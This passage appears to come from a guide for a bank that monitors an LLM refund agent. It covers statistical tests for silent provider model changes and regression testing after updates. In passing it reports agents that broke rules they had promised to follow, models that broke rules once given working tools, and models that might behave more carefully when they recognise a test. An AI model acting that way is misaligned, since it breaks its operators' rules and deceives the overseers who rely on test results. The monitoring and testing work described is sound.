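4. Mix the old and new replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. Repeat this 1,000 times.
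5. Raise an alarm if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity among old replies) + (average similarity among new replies) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

If two replies share 30 positions on average, whether both are old, both are new, or there is one of each, the distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If a new version opens its replies with a different phrase, old and new replies might share only 24 positions on average, which gives a distance of 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. The shuffling in step 4 is a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so shuffling them shows how large a distance chance can produce.

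In simulations, the test typically detected a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The changes included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a version of Meta's Llama as served by one company. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

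The test is much weaker when a change is small or affects few requests. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, it did no better than chance when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised version. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model at its worst, so this test could easily miss a similar fault.

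Other text-based checks were no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's, but the classifiers were right about half the time, about the same as guessing. Asking a model what it is revealed at best its family and developer.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Some providers will return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the chosen token. These log-probabilities contain far more information than the text. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 55%, the token will usually still appear, but its log-probability will show the fall.

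Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues developed, needs a prompt of one letter and an answer of one token:

1. Send "x" about ten times for the baseline and ten times for the check, and record the log-probabilities returned each time.
2. If a token is missing from one answer's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability over the baseline and over the check.
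4. Calculate the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where n is the number of tokens, āᵢ the average for token i in the baseline and b̄ᵢ its average in the check.

Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60 to −0.62, −1.05 and −2.57. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so S is 0.10. A permutation test then shows whether an S this large is unusual. If only two of 1,000 random regroupings of the answers give an S of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.002 and the bank can be fairly confident that something has changed.

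Sending the letter "x" as a prompt could reveal a change in the model behind an agent that handles refunds. According to Chauvin and colleagues, further training or quantisation typically alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its answers to unrelated prompts too. They tried 16 prompts, and the longest did only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

### Prompts where two tokens are nearly tied

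Many providers don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from the text alone. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost the same score. The formula for temperature shows why these prompts are useful. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, the leading one appears with probability:

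| Gap between the two scores | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 99.3% |
| 1.00 | 73.1% | Almost 100% |
| 1.05 | 74.1% | Almost 100% |

Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.05. At temperature 1, the bank would need roughly 25,000 answers before and after the update to tell 50% from 51.2% reliably. At temperature 0.01, the same update turns an even split into near-certainty, which the bank can detect with about ten answers. A low temperature helps only if the tokens were tied before the update. If the gap was already 1, the model picks the leading token every time before and after the update, so the bank can't detect the change.

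Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change to the model's weights goes to zero if a single token is most likely. If two or more tokens tie for most likely, the ratio grows without limit for almost every possible change.

Exact ties are common in practice, even though scores can take so many values that ties should almost never happen. The researchers attribute this to rounding and to fluctuations between identical requests. B3IT finds ties by sending random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It then samples each of these "border inputs" 50 times as a baseline.

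Each check collects three answers to each of five border inputs. When the model is equally likely to give either of two answers to an input, all three will match a quarter of the time by chance, so matching answers to one input are only weak evidence that the model has changed. All five inputs would get matching answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks, so if that happens, the model has probably changed. The bank would then have to search for new border inputs before it could continue monitoring.

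### Results on small changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all. They trained some versions for between one and 512 further steps, and in others they deleted a fraction of the weights or added random noise to them. They measured each method by its AUC, the quantity A in the Gini formula, which here is the probability that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one.

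| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard test | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the clearest advantage of tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. The costs are for GPT-4.1 and cover one answer to each prompt every hour. At that rate, a sample of ten answers would take ten hours to collect. A bank that wanted a full new sample every hour would pay about ten times as much, which for tracking is still under two dollars a year.

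Tracking was also the most sensitive method when the researchers deleted weights. It reliably detected the loss of about 0.1% of them, while the algebra questions worked only when about 6% were deleted, and equality testing only when half were.

B3IT, a later method, reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year in tests on a larger set of nine models. The best version of equality testing scored 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

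These results have two limitations for a bank. The largest model in either test had nine billion parameters, probably far fewer than the model behind the bank's agent. The benchmark also covered only changes to the weights. It included no new system prompts, stricter safety filters or routing faults, which are the changes a pinned version protects against least.

### Changes found in live services

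Because tracking is cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could run it every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's answers with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because their weights are public and fixed. One of the other three affected GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes, but they were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years. By the rule of three, that rules out only rates above about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. xAI's endpoints had one change in a combined 2.8 years, which is below that limit, so the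 survey can't show that OpenAI's endpoints were more stable.

The researchers had no independent record of what the providers had done. They asked four providers about suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details, though one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The strict alarm rule makes it unlikely that many of the 37 were chance fluctuations, but it also means smaller changes went uncounted.

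In a shorter trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One is well supported by the public change log of the hosting company Together AI, which records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

Another confirmed case came from Stability Monitor, a system that Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence of change with the betting method used in anytime-valid tests. In December 2025 it flagged a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, nearly every round of requests to another host of the same model had triggered an alarm. A bank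 using that endpoint would have learned that the service was unstable, but it couldn't have used the alarms to date any particular update.

### What works on the newest models

The cheapest methods depend on features that the leading providers often restrict. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock as returning none.

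Minimum output lengths are less of an obstacle. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. Paying for 16 tokens instead of one would raise the yearly cost of tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70.

B3IT has a more serious problem, because it needs a temperature near zero, which neither GPT-6 Astra nor the latest version of Anthropic's API lets customers set. It also failed on two endpoints because the service hid the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how long they searched and whether they included reasoning models. But they chose endpoints costing at most 50 cents per million tokens on average, which excludes most of the models a bank would use for an agent.

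A bank that uses one of the newest closed models will therefore probably need a method that works at the provider's own settings. The most practical may be the test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026). They designed it to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but the bank can use it with its own baseline.

The method is to ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have strong and distinctive preferences in such choices, even when told to choose at random. The baseline is 1,000 answers to each of five questions, and a check is 50 more answers to each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. For example, if a model chose blue in 600 of 1,000 baseline answers but 20 of 50 in a later check, chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in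 200 checks. The method then combines the five results into one p-value.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, substituting each one for every other. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. A baseline for GPT-6 Sol costs 69 cents and each check costs 3.5 cents, so daily checks would cost the bank about 13 dollars a year. The test hasn't yet been shown to detect a minor update to the same model, which is harder than telling two models apart.

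An agent's choice of tool may reveal more about its underlying model than its choice of a colour. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which it picks. With 1,000 requests per model, the test told nine OpenAI models apart in all 36 pairwise comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also added hidden system prompts to unchanged models. Their test raised an alarm in one of 15 cases, and model equality testing did so in ten. They count these as false alarms because they want to know whether a seller is honest about the model. The bank would want to know about new hidden instructions, since these could affect refunds, so model equality testing, the more sensitive test, may suit it better. The bank could also run both tests. If the replies have changed but the tool choices haven't, new instructions or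 serving software are a more likely cause than a new model.

| Method | Requests per check | What the provider must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 | Text replies |
| Log-probability tracking | About 10 | Log-probabilities |
| B3IT | 15 | A temperature near zero and a visible first token |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Text replies |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Text replies |
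| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | Tool calls |

Whichever method the bank chooses, it has to keep its own test prompts and settings fixed. When Miao and colleagues added a neutral system prompt or shortened the permitted answer, their test often raised false alarms for some models. The bank should therefore send the test prompts directly to the model and keep the test settings the same even when the agent's instructions change.

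Daily checks at the 5% level would also give about 18 false alarms a year. The simplest remedy is to repeat any check that raises an alarm. If the two results are independent, both will be false about once in 400 days, and the repeat costs a few cents. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence across rounds, which is more rigorous but can be slow. It detected a new model, a quantised model and new serving software at the next round, but took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

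When a provider moves customers to a new version gradually, each answer may come from either the old version or the new one. If the bank has baselines for both, it can estimate the share of answers coming from each. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 250 requests were enough to estimate an even split to within about six percentage points. The bank could use such an estimate to work out roughly how many of the week's refunds the new version had handled.

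### What an alarm leaves open

The bank can't tell from any of these tests what has changed, because a new model, a new hidden prompt or a replacement chip can each alter the answers. The most sensitive methods will also detect changes that no customer would notice, such as one step of further training, which probably wouldn't change any refunds.

The size of the difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming exercises differed. Some endpoints were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both did badly in different ways. An alarm from a detector is therefore not enough reason on its own for a bank to stop its agent.

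It should still investigate, because by the earlier calculation, 500-dollar inquiries would pay for themselves even if only one alarm in 50 came with a rise in wrong refunds as large as in the example. The next step is to test whether the agent now acts differently.

The absence of an alarm is also only limited evidence that the model hasn't changed. Test prompts such as the letter "x" or a choice of colours won't trigger a safety filter that reacts to talk of fraud. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that a provider could make its models' answers shorter at busy times without affecting the first token. The bank can detect more of these changes by including a few invented customer conversations among its test prompts, though longer replies vary more and cost more to compare.

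### Proof of which model ran

With the provider's help, the bank could replace much of this guesswork with a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the provider show that it ran a particular model without disclosing the weights. In the procedure *NanoZK* (2026) describes, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. It then sends a proof with each answer, and the customer checks the proof against the code. If the provider changed the weights, the proof would no longer match, so the customer could tell from one answer, rather than hundreds, whether the model had changed.

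The obstacle has been the amount of computation. An earlier system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *From Models to Services*. That might be acceptable for one spot check a day, but not for a customer waiting in a chat. In November, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presented a method that produces proofs for individual responses without changing the provider's normal serving software. The proofs are meant to cover the numerical precision, hidden prompt and amount of reasoning as well as the model. In tests on five models, the method didn't wrongly reject any of about 3.8 million pieces of honest calculation.

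Another approach needs less computation. If the provider discloses the random seed its software used to pick each token, an auditor with a trusted copy of the model can rerun the request and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with tests that compare only the overall distribution of answers. For a closed model, the provider would have to trust the auditor with the weights.

The other approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues found that a small model running this way produced about 3% less text per second with 64 requests at once, and about 15% less with a single request.

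All of these need the provider's cooperation, which a single bank is unlikely to get from a large provider. A bank that did obtain proofs would still have to check what they covered. A commitment to the weights doesn't cover a safety filter that runs outside the model, so the proofs would remain valid even if the provider tightened the filter.

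## Testing whether the agent's behaviour has changed

The bank can check whether a model change has altered the agent's behaviour by giving the old and new versions the same customer cases and comparing their actions. A regression test does this with a fixed set of cases, run before and after a change to find what has got worse.

### A changed model, a changed agent and a worse one

An agent may act much the same after a model update. If the bank's code supplies the account number and blocks refunds above 2,500 dollars, no model update can change the account number or the limit. Any competent model will probably issue the same refund for a plain duplicate charge, even if it words the reply quite differently. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents on 250 programming tasks. In nine pairs the new version clearly solved more tasks,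 and the differences in the other eleven could have been chance.

A model can also improve overall but get worse at one task, even one very similar to a task it improved at. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested OpenAI models on spotting toxic comments. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on comments from sources such as news sites, but lowered it by 16.8 points on discussions among programmers. A bank's agent might similarly get better at handling card disputes and worse at handling overdraft fees.

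### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which dealt with image classifiers, measured them with the negative flip rate,

NFR = (cases right before and wrong after) / (all cases).

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models and sorted each case into one of four outcomes. The bank might find the following on 500 refund cases.

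| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 478 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 3 | 7 |

The negative flip rate is 12 / 500, or 2.4%. Accuracy falls by only 1.8 points, from 98.0% to 96.2%, because the three repaired cases offset some of the flips. (The old version does worse here than in live use because the test set contains many difficult cases.)

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that the cases both versions get wrong also deserve attention, since users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes. A bank has a stronger reason to check these cases, because the new mistake may lose more money. If the old version wrongly refunded 40 dollars and the new one wrongly refunds 400, the case still counts as wrong under both versions, which hides the larger loss. Echterhoff and colleagues reduced negative flips by up to 40% with an extra component trained to keep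 the new model close to the old one, but this requires access to the model's weights.

New versions often fail tasks that the old version solved, even when the update is a clear improvement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates of small open-weight models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. The old versions solved between 121 and 296 problems in one programming set, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

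The bank has to run the cases because Sheng and Lu found no signal that predicted reliably across tasks and updates which ones would flip. On multiple-choice questions, flips tended to be cases where the old model had low confidence, but this pattern was weaker for mathematics and programming. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, and reported a clear net gain in only one of three examples.

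### Building the test set by action class

As with its samples of live actions, the bank should build a separate test set for each action class and make the refund set the largest. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact, frozen set of core workflows and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the provider, model version, prompt templates or main source documents change. The refund set could contain four kinds of case.

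| Kind of case | Example | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The bank charged a 40-dollar fee twice | Refund 40 dollars to that account |
| Edge of permission | A customer is owed 2,501 dollars | Pass the case to an employee |
| Refuse or ask | Two charges fit the customer's description | Ask which one the customer means |
| Past incident | A complaint like one that led to wrong refunds last year | Apply the fee rule correctly |

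The agent has no tool for changing the phone number that receives security codes, but the bank's tests should still include customers who ask it to. A new version might claim to have made the change or try to make it some other way.

Staff should use the bank's rules to decide the right action for each test case. If the bank instead recorded whatever the old version did as the right action, a new version that corrected the old one's mistakes would fail the test.

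The cases have to run in a simulated environment, where copies of the agent's tools read and write invented records and no money moves. Before each run, the software restores the accounts and the date to what they were when the customer complained. Playing back the tool results from the original conversation isn't enough, because a new version may look up the customer's fee plan where the old one looked up last month's charges, and the recording would have no result for that lookup.

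### Scoring the action and its arguments

Two replies with very different wording can lead to the same refund, so comparing wording would raise an alarm after almost every update. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises operators of industrial equipment to replay recorded faults after each update. A separate validator then checks whether each response is acceptable, whatever its wording. The tutorial considers broken output formats more likely than worse reasoning, and easier to detect.

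*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that suits refunds well. A tool call is correct if the model picks the expected function and each argument matches one of the accepted values. For the duplicate fee, the correct call would be to the refund tool, with 40 dollars and account X as the arguments.

The kind of error matters too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, calls too malformed for software to read made up 30% of the smallest model's failures, 7% of a larger model's and under 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Gemini mostly failed by filling in wrong arguments. At the bank, a malformed refund request leaves a customer waiting, but a well-formed request for the wrong amount makes the bank pay that amount. An update that replaced the first kind of error with the second could cost the bank far more without changing the pass rate.

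The test should check the order of actions only where a rule requires one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that agents choose similar types of action from one run to the next but vary the order. The test can pass a run whether the agent reads the fee policy before or after checking the balance, but it should fail a run in which the agent issues a refund before the identity check.

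Watching the agent act is a much better test than asking it how it would behave. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), two open-weight models refused improper requests when they could only write text, but broke the rules at substantial rates when given the same prompts and working tools.

Fiedler's warning that a grader may judge some models better than others also applies to successive versions of a model. Li had three graders judge the coding agents' work without running it. They typically accepted between 40% and 66% of failed attempts, and were more likely to accept a failure if it came from a more capable agent. After one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, software tests showed a drop of 0.4 points, but two of the graders reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. The bank can avoid this problem for refunds by comparing the simulated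 ledger with the expected entries. Messages are harder to check, so people will have to read at least a sample of them.

### A paired test on 500 refunds

Is a split of 12 negative flips to 3 repairs more than chance? The 485 cases with the same result under both versions don't help to decide which version is better. If neither were better, each of the other 15 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

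p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 1,152 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035,

where the four numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one, two or three repairs among 15 changed cases. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result is below the conventional 5% level, so the bank has fair evidence that the new version is worse on these cases. If it had compared ten errors with 19 as though they came from two unrelated sets of cases, p would have been about 0.09.

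The test counts cases without weighting them by cost. Suppose the 12 new errors were wrongful refusals costing 40 dollars each, and the three repaired errors were wrong refunds costing 2,000 dollars each. The new version would then save the bank 5,520 dollars on these cases, even though it had failed the test. The bank should look at the loss as well as the p-value, and read the cases that flipped between right and wrong.

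A test set of this size can easily miss a moderate change. Li gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a difference four times in five:

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²,

where d is the share of cases on which the versions differ and Δ the difference in their success rates. With d at 3% and Δ at 1.8 points, as in the example, the bank would need roughly 720 cases. With 500, it would detect such a change only a little more than half the time.

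Larger changes are much easier to find. The update that raised the rate of wrong refunds from 0.1% to 2% would cause about ten errors in 500 ordinary cases, and the paired test would detect it about 85% of the time. Running the cases once on each version would cost about $90 at the token prices quoted earlier for extended access, while waiting for the same evidence from live refunds would cost thousands of dollars.

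### Running the old version against itself

Some results would flip between pass and fail even if the model hadn't changed. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent ran through 32 scenarios five times with identical settings. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, though its overall score hardly changed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of 50 tasks, depending on the model. Single tool calls seem much more consistent. When Chen and colleagues ran 150 calls ten times each at temperature zero, the result changed at least once on only 0.7% to 2.7% of them.

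In a fair comparison, chance changes about as many results from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the paired test allows for this. The comparison is biased if the bank chooses cases by how the old version did on them and then reuses those results as the old version's score. Suppose the test set includes 60 borderline refunds that the bank picked because the old version got them right, though it would get each one right only nine times in ten. A new version that behaved the same way would get about six wrong, and none could change from wrong to right. A split of six to zero gives a p-value of 0.03, so the bank would probably blame the update even though it hadn't changed the agent's behaviour.

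Test cases taken from past incidents cause the opposite error. A case that the old version fails three times in ten may enter the set because of one failure. If the new version passes it, the change will look like a repair, but the old version would usually have passed a second attempt too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that recorded passes tended to get worse on repetition and recorded failures tended to get better, and that the two effects cancelled out in the average.

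The bank can address this by rerunning the old version alongside the new one, on the same days and with the same settings. If a case's result flips between versions, the bank can run that case ten more times on each. If the old version gets it right ten times and the new one twice, the update has almost certainly changed how the agent handles it. Scores of eight and seven would suggest the case was unstable all along. The original runs shouldn't count towards these scores, because the bank used them to select the cases.

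*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of each of two small open-weight models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten runs per question. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other, but Cacioli classed the results on 21% and 28% of the questions as reliably better or worse. For the first model, comparing single runs missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find were not reliable.

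These figures probably overstate how much changed. For the first pair, Cacioli counted a shift of two answers in ten as a reliable change. Even without an update, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would shift by at least that much in about half of comparisons between two sets of ten runs. The bank should set a stricter standard for counting a change in borderline cases than in cases the old version always gets right.

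Repeated runs also measure consistency, which an average success rate may not show. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of a benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed about 2% of them all eight times, so it was much more likely to succeed on some tasks than others. The bank could report the share of refund cases that each version gets right in every run.

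If the provider changes the model without disclosing it, the old version may no longer exist by the time the bank wants to rerun it. The bank should therefore run the whole set several times when it approves a version and keep the results. Ten runs of 500 cases would cost about 450 dollars at the same prices.

### Instructions that suited the old model

Ma and colleagues show why the test should include the bank's own instructions. They took five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update. They tried four prompts on 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions among programmers. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when accuracy rose, at least one answer got worse in 87.9% of cases.

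The same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Between two dated versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included examples. A developer using the alias would have received this update automatically.

Ma and colleagues recommend testing by "slice" (a group of similar cases), because single answers flip too often and an overall average is too coarse. Among the programmers' discussions, toxic ones made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of the regressions. The bank could likewise divide its refund cases by type of fee. They also found that in 63.8% of regressions the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so updates also affect cases that aren't borderline.

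The models are old and the task was sorting text, so these rates probably don't carry over to a current agent. Revising prompts for a new model still takes a lot of work, though. The company described in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), whose system handles 5.3 million chats a month, has had to change models about once a year. At Tursio, the company behind *Prompt Migration* (2025), the first change of model took a couple of months, and a structured method later cut this to a couple of weeks. A bank with 60 days' notice might need all of it for its first change.

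### Contracts, risk categories and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose organising these tests in three parts. A production contract sets measurable requirements for the model. A test suite groups prompts into risk categories and scores each category separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and sends any violation for review before the deployer adopts the update. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce correctly formatted output every time and commit no security violations.

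A bank could write a similar contract for refunds. It might require the agent to choose the right action in 98% of ordinary cases and never to exceed its permissions. The OCC is interested in rare harmful events, which is a reason to set a separate limit on exceeding permissions rather than use a single score.

The trial on seven Claude models described earlier tested this method. The models ranged from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and the 25 prompts covered programming tasks in authentication, data validation and structured output. The researchers collected the replies by hand from Anthropic's web interface. They ran the code against tests where they could, and checked format and compliance with instructions themselves.

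Database and authentication functions stayed fairly stable, while structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt specified Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Some models added explanations when the prompt specified code only. Any of these could break an application that requires a fixed format, and an overall score for correct answers might not reveal the problem.

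Chishti and colleagues call their work exploratory and describe their thresholds as intuitive and not statistically calibrated. They report examples instead of pass rates, so it isn't clear how often each problem occurred. Several comparisons, such as Haiku with Opus, are between different products, not successive versions of one. The models also had no tools to act with. The study supports scoring risk categories separately, but a bank can't base its own thresholds on the study.

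### Experiments that swap an agent's model

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the bank's question in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They kept an agent's persona, memory and rules fixed and switched the model among GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They tested the agent on 96 workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Most scenarios included pressure to break a rule, such as urgency or a manager's demand. They ran each scenario five times with each model in each of four set-ups, for a total of 5,760 runs.

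| Comparison | Difference in rate of compliant choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and GLM | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| DeepSeek and GLM | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |
| Each model and itself, in a new session | 0.2 to 0.8 points | All include zero |

Kang and colleagues conclude that two of the three swaps changed the agent's behaviour and one didn't. The interval for the second swap only just excludes zero, and they did not correct for testing several pairs. The interval for the third is wide enough to include a change as large as the first, so the result doesn't show that the third swap was safe.

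The clearest finding is that agents sometimes broke rules they had promised to follow. Before each scenario, the agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and in every run a grader rated its commitment to the rules as strong or absolute. The agent still broke the rules in between 2.9% and 6.2% of runs in the standard set-up. A bank would therefore learn almost nothing by only asking a new version whether it would follow the refund policy.

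The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and made no clear difference to the other two models. Instructions that keep one version within policy may therefore have little effect on the next version. The scenarios were multiple choice, and the swaps were between unrelated models, so a routine update might change behaviour less.

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use tools for online shopping, travel planning and web search. Partway through a series of linked tasks, a new model replaced the old one and inherited its history. The new model tended to adopt the old one's habits. In the shopping tasks, a large Qwen model that took over from a small one mentioned budgets and checking much less often than usual, almost as rarely as the small model did. When the small model took over from the large one, it mentioned them more often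 than usual.

When the large model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the small model's full history and 29.9% with a summary of it. When the small model took over from the large one, it did better with the full history, completing 28.6% of the remaining tasks against 14.7% with a summary. The same pattern held when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with matching earlier successes and failures, so inherited mistakes don't fully explain the differences.

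This means the bank's test could understate a change if every case contains a long conversation with the old version. The new version might imitate the old one at first and behave differently once customers start new conversations. The bank should test both continued and new conversations. If its agent keeps notes about customers between conversations, it should also try the new model on the old notes, as *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises. According to Kang and colleagues, that study found that changing models shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, up or down, when the notes were compressed prose, while notes in a fixed format transferred reliably.

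### What a passed test can miss

The first weakness is coverage, because a test set can miss rare types of case. If one type of complaint makes up one in 1,000 refund requests, a random set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Choosing cases by type helps, but only for types that someone has thought of. Chishti and colleagues point out that tests written in everyday language don't yet have established ways to measure coverage, as ordinary software tests do.

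Chen and colleagues changed requests slightly without altering their meaning, for example by removing extra spaces or adding a general reminder to use the tools. Average accuracy barely changed, but which cases passed varied far more than it did between identical runs. A test set with one wording per complaint may therefore miss failures that would occur if a customer worded the same complaint slightly differently. The bank can add a few rewordings of each important case, as long as it tests both versions on the same ones.

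Test cases also go out of date. If the bank abolishes a fee in September, a refund that was wrong in March may now be right, and a version of the agent that follows the new policy will fail the test. Someone should review the expected actions whenever the policy changes, and add cases for new incidents as they occur.

A test set also becomes less informative if staff keep rewriting the agent's instructions until every case passes, because the instructions may then work for little besides those cases. *Prompt Migration* partly guards against this by repairing prompts on one set and then running a separate regression test. The bank could keep 100 refund cases hidden from the people who write the instructions.

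Simulated tools usually respond faster and more reliably than real ones. The bank's live ledger may respond slowly or show a refund only after several minutes, and an agent that doesn't wait might issue the refund twice. The simulation should include delays and error messages like those in the logs. Customers are harder to simulate. A script can't answer an unexpected question, and if a language model plays the customer, its provider may update that model too.

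Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. An account belonging to "Test User 1", with a balance of exactly 1,000 dollars, is an obvious clue. If the model is more careful in tests than with real customers, its test results will look too good. Altered copies of real records, with realistic names, dates and balances, make recognition less likely. The bank can also present the same refunds in an obviously artificial form and a realistic one, and use the paired test to compare the results. A clear difference would be reason to distrust the artificial cases. But a model that recognised both forms would show no difference, so the bank still needs to count errors in live use.

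## What to do when a threshold is crossed or a version changes

A bank can respond to an alarm or a new model version in five basic ways: log the event, run its regression tests (the suite), require an employee to approve each action, suspend the action, or revert the agent to an earlier version. If the bank matches these responses to triggers and action classes in advance, staff don't have to argue about which to use during an incident.

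| Trigger | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version announced, retirement date near, or change planned by the bank | Log | Run the suite | Run the suite | Run the suite |
| Alias moved, or returned identifier changed | Run the suite | Run the suite | Require approval | Suspend |
| Detector alarm that a repeat check confirms | Log | Run the suite | Require approval | Require approval |
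| Incident reported by the provider | Log | Run the suite | Require approval | Suspend |
| Warning level crossed | Log | Run the suite | Run the suite | Suspend |
| Stop level crossed | Run the suite | Revert | Suspend | Suspend |

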